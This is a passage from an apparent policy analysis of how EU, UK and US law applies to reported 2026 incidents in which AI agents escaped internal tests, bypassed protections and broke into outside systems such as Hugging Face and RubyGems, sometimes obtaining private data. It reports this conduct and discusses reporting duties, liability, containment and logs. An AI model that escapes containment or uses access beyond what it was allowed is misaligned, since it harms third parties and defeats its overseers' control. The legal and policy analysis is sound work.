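The Commission has also described the Act's reach more broadly, telling Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. That would include internal tests. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This broader reading is compatible with the exemption if the duties apply throughout but the AI Office acts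 only when a test affects the EU. However, the Commission hasn't explained publicly how the exemption fits with duties that start before release.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. The answer may also differ between models. Euronews describes the models as not yet on the EU market, but Stan names OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, among those that escaped. If a model was already on sale, its developer would find it harder to rely on an exemption for work before release. A fined company could ask the EU's courts to decide, which might take years.

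### What counts as a serious incident

Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay and describe their response. The RubyGems case shows how uncertain this duty is. The site stopped accepting new registrations for four days from May 12 and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved and said they had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information.

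A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Soares says the report was required, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. Four days without new registrations might not be enough if the test is damage, but if the test is loss of control, an agent's unauthorized entry into another organization's system would count even if it did nothing harmful there.

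Lawyers and advisers disagree about other cases too. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not qualify. Hennis (2026), by contrast, argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI reported something the Act may not have required it to. As Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

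A clearer threshold would have drawbacks too. If every unauthorized login were reportable, 36 people could receive more reports than they could read. If only major damage counted, the AI Office would learn little from near misses, such as an agent that entered a hospital's network and left without changing anything. A reasonable compromise might be to require a short notice for every unauthorized entry and a full report only for serious damage.

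### Who answers to the victims

A fine under the AI Act wouldn't compensate Hugging Face or RubyGems. Under the Product Liability Directive, Gori told Soares, a company may defend itself by saying that it lost control of its product unwillingly. This defense makes sense for goods stolen from a warehouse. When an agent gets out by itself, Gori asks whether the company need only say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it. Examining the company's precautions seems better, because otherwise a developer with careless security could use the same defense as one that had taken every reasonable precaution.

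Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit, which OpenAI calls baseless, is the most direct attempt so far to apply an existing law to what agents did. Liability under hacking laws usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI had instructed its agents to solve test problems, not to enter Hugging Face. The court may have to decide whether a company can knowingly break into a system when none of its employees chose to. OpenAI's staff received a warning in June and let the test continue, which could matter to that decision.

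The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that on October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents. The FTC didn't need a law on agents to issue these demands. But like the AI Office's requests, they are a way to gather evidence and don't establish that either company broke the law.

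### The UK's enquiries

On October 8, 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's own AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. The ICO said that agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorized channels and reached external systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had taken the same position in its January report.

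This principle would apply to the online shop's refund agent if the shop sold to British customers. If the agent opened one customer's medical complaint while settling another customer's claim, the shop couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to look there.

The EU's argument about testing mostly does not arise for the ICO, because data protection law applies when an organization handles personal data, whether or not it has put a product on the market. This strengthens the case for ICO action over the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents obtained some private data. But if an agent deleted a company's source code without touching any personal data, the ICO would have little basis to act.

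These were only enquiries, and the ICO had found nobody in breach, as Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, points out in *AI agents*. The ICO's record with the same companies suggests pressure can work, but slowly. After two years of scrutiny, ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made or promised changes such as clearer information about how they use people's data.

In the same announcement, the ICO acknowledged that current methods of training models make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government, as Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports. Neely takes this as a sign that existing rules won't answer every hard case about agents. However, the ICO was discussing the data that developers use to train models, not what agents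 do afterwards, so its admission is weak evidence that agents need their own law. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* says more generally that AI may test how people interpret and apply the data rules.

The ICO's call for evidence is more relevant to agents. It ran for six weeks, until November 20, and covered six themes, including security, record-keeping and who counts as the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. The replies will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The controller question arises even for the refund agent, because the shop decides that the agent should settle claims, but the software company may decide which details it keeps in memory.

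*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO's call asked about keeping users' sessions separate, logs that reveal tampering, and agent IDs with six parts. A regulator of chatbots would have less reason to ask about most of these. The ICO is therefore developing expectations specifically for agents, but under a law that applies to everyone who handles personal data.

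### Powers on paper and powers in use

After Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also believes the legal powers exist. He notes that the AI Office can obtain access to models, evaluate them independently, require changes and order recalls. Defenders of existing law can add that regulators in the EU, UK and US began asking questions within months, without waiting for new legislation.

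Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, thinks information requests are necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says that even if the AI Office used its strongest power and restricted a model, the developer could say it had shut that model down and was now using another. He would rather know which powers could prevent the next incident.

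The defenders are right about what the law permits, at least for models already on the market. Their case is weaker on enforcement, because the AI Office has so far only requested information about these incidents. Benifei himself says the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. If it opens formal investigations and uses its right to examine the models, its enforcement record could look much better in a year.

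### Which gaps a category for agents would close

| Gap | Main cause | Would a category for agents close it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Act may not cover an escape during internal tests | The exemption for testing | Only if the new rules also covered tests |
| Companies don't know which incidents they must report | Unclear wording | Partly, by naming unauthorized access as a trigger |
| Companies may miss incidents or keep them quiet | Poor detection and regulators' limited access | No |
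| The AI Office reacted months after the first incident | The start date of its powers, and perhaps staffing | No |
| Victims may not be able to hold anyone liable | Laws that depend on intent or control | Yes, if the operator had to answer for its agent's actions |
| Investigators may lack records of what an agent did | Few logging duties outside high-risk uses | Yes, if the category required logs |

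A new law for agents with the same testing exemption would lead to the same argument between Scannell and the Commission. Lawmakers could instead narrow the exemption so that it no longer protects a test once it affects outsiders. They could also require companies to contain dangerous models during tests. Pandit suggests that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. Such a rule would matter mainly for agents, since a chatbot without tools cannot act on outside systems. But the AI Office already asks about containment without relying on the "agent" label.

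Changing the label wouldn't help anyone detect incidents either. Anthropic and most of the organizations its agents entered were slow to notice, and the Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen that many other incidents may go unreported. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, several civil society groups blame the Act's reliance on what companies say about themselves. They call for the EU to develop the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. That would take skilled staff and access to the companies' records.

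Liability is a better argument for treating agents separately. A law could make a company responsible for its agent's unauthorized access as though an employee had broken in on the company's behalf. Victims would then not have to prove that a person intended the break-in. But lawmakers would have to decide whether the company is still liable when an attacker has taken control of the agent, because automatic liability could punish a careful company for someone else's crime.

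The ICO's questions about IDs and logs also concern problems that agents make worse. An ID would do little to help in a break-in, since an agent using someone else's password wouldn't present its own credentials. A log that reveals tampering would be more useful because investigators could use it to reconstruct what happened. The ICO can ask for such records when personal data is involved, but a wider duty would probably need new legislation.

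Most of these cases involve large AI developers and their tests, so we can learn less from them about companies that only use agents. Suppose the refund agent found a courier's password in a customer's message and used it to check a delivery. The testing exemption would not apply, because the shop was using a finished product. Data protection law would cover any names and addresses the agent saw on the courier's system. But the AI Act doesn't class settling refunds as a high-risk use, so it wouldn't have required the shop to keep logs or manage this risk beforehand. A category for agents could add those duties, as could a rule for any AI system that can log in to other companies' systems, whether or not it is called an agent.
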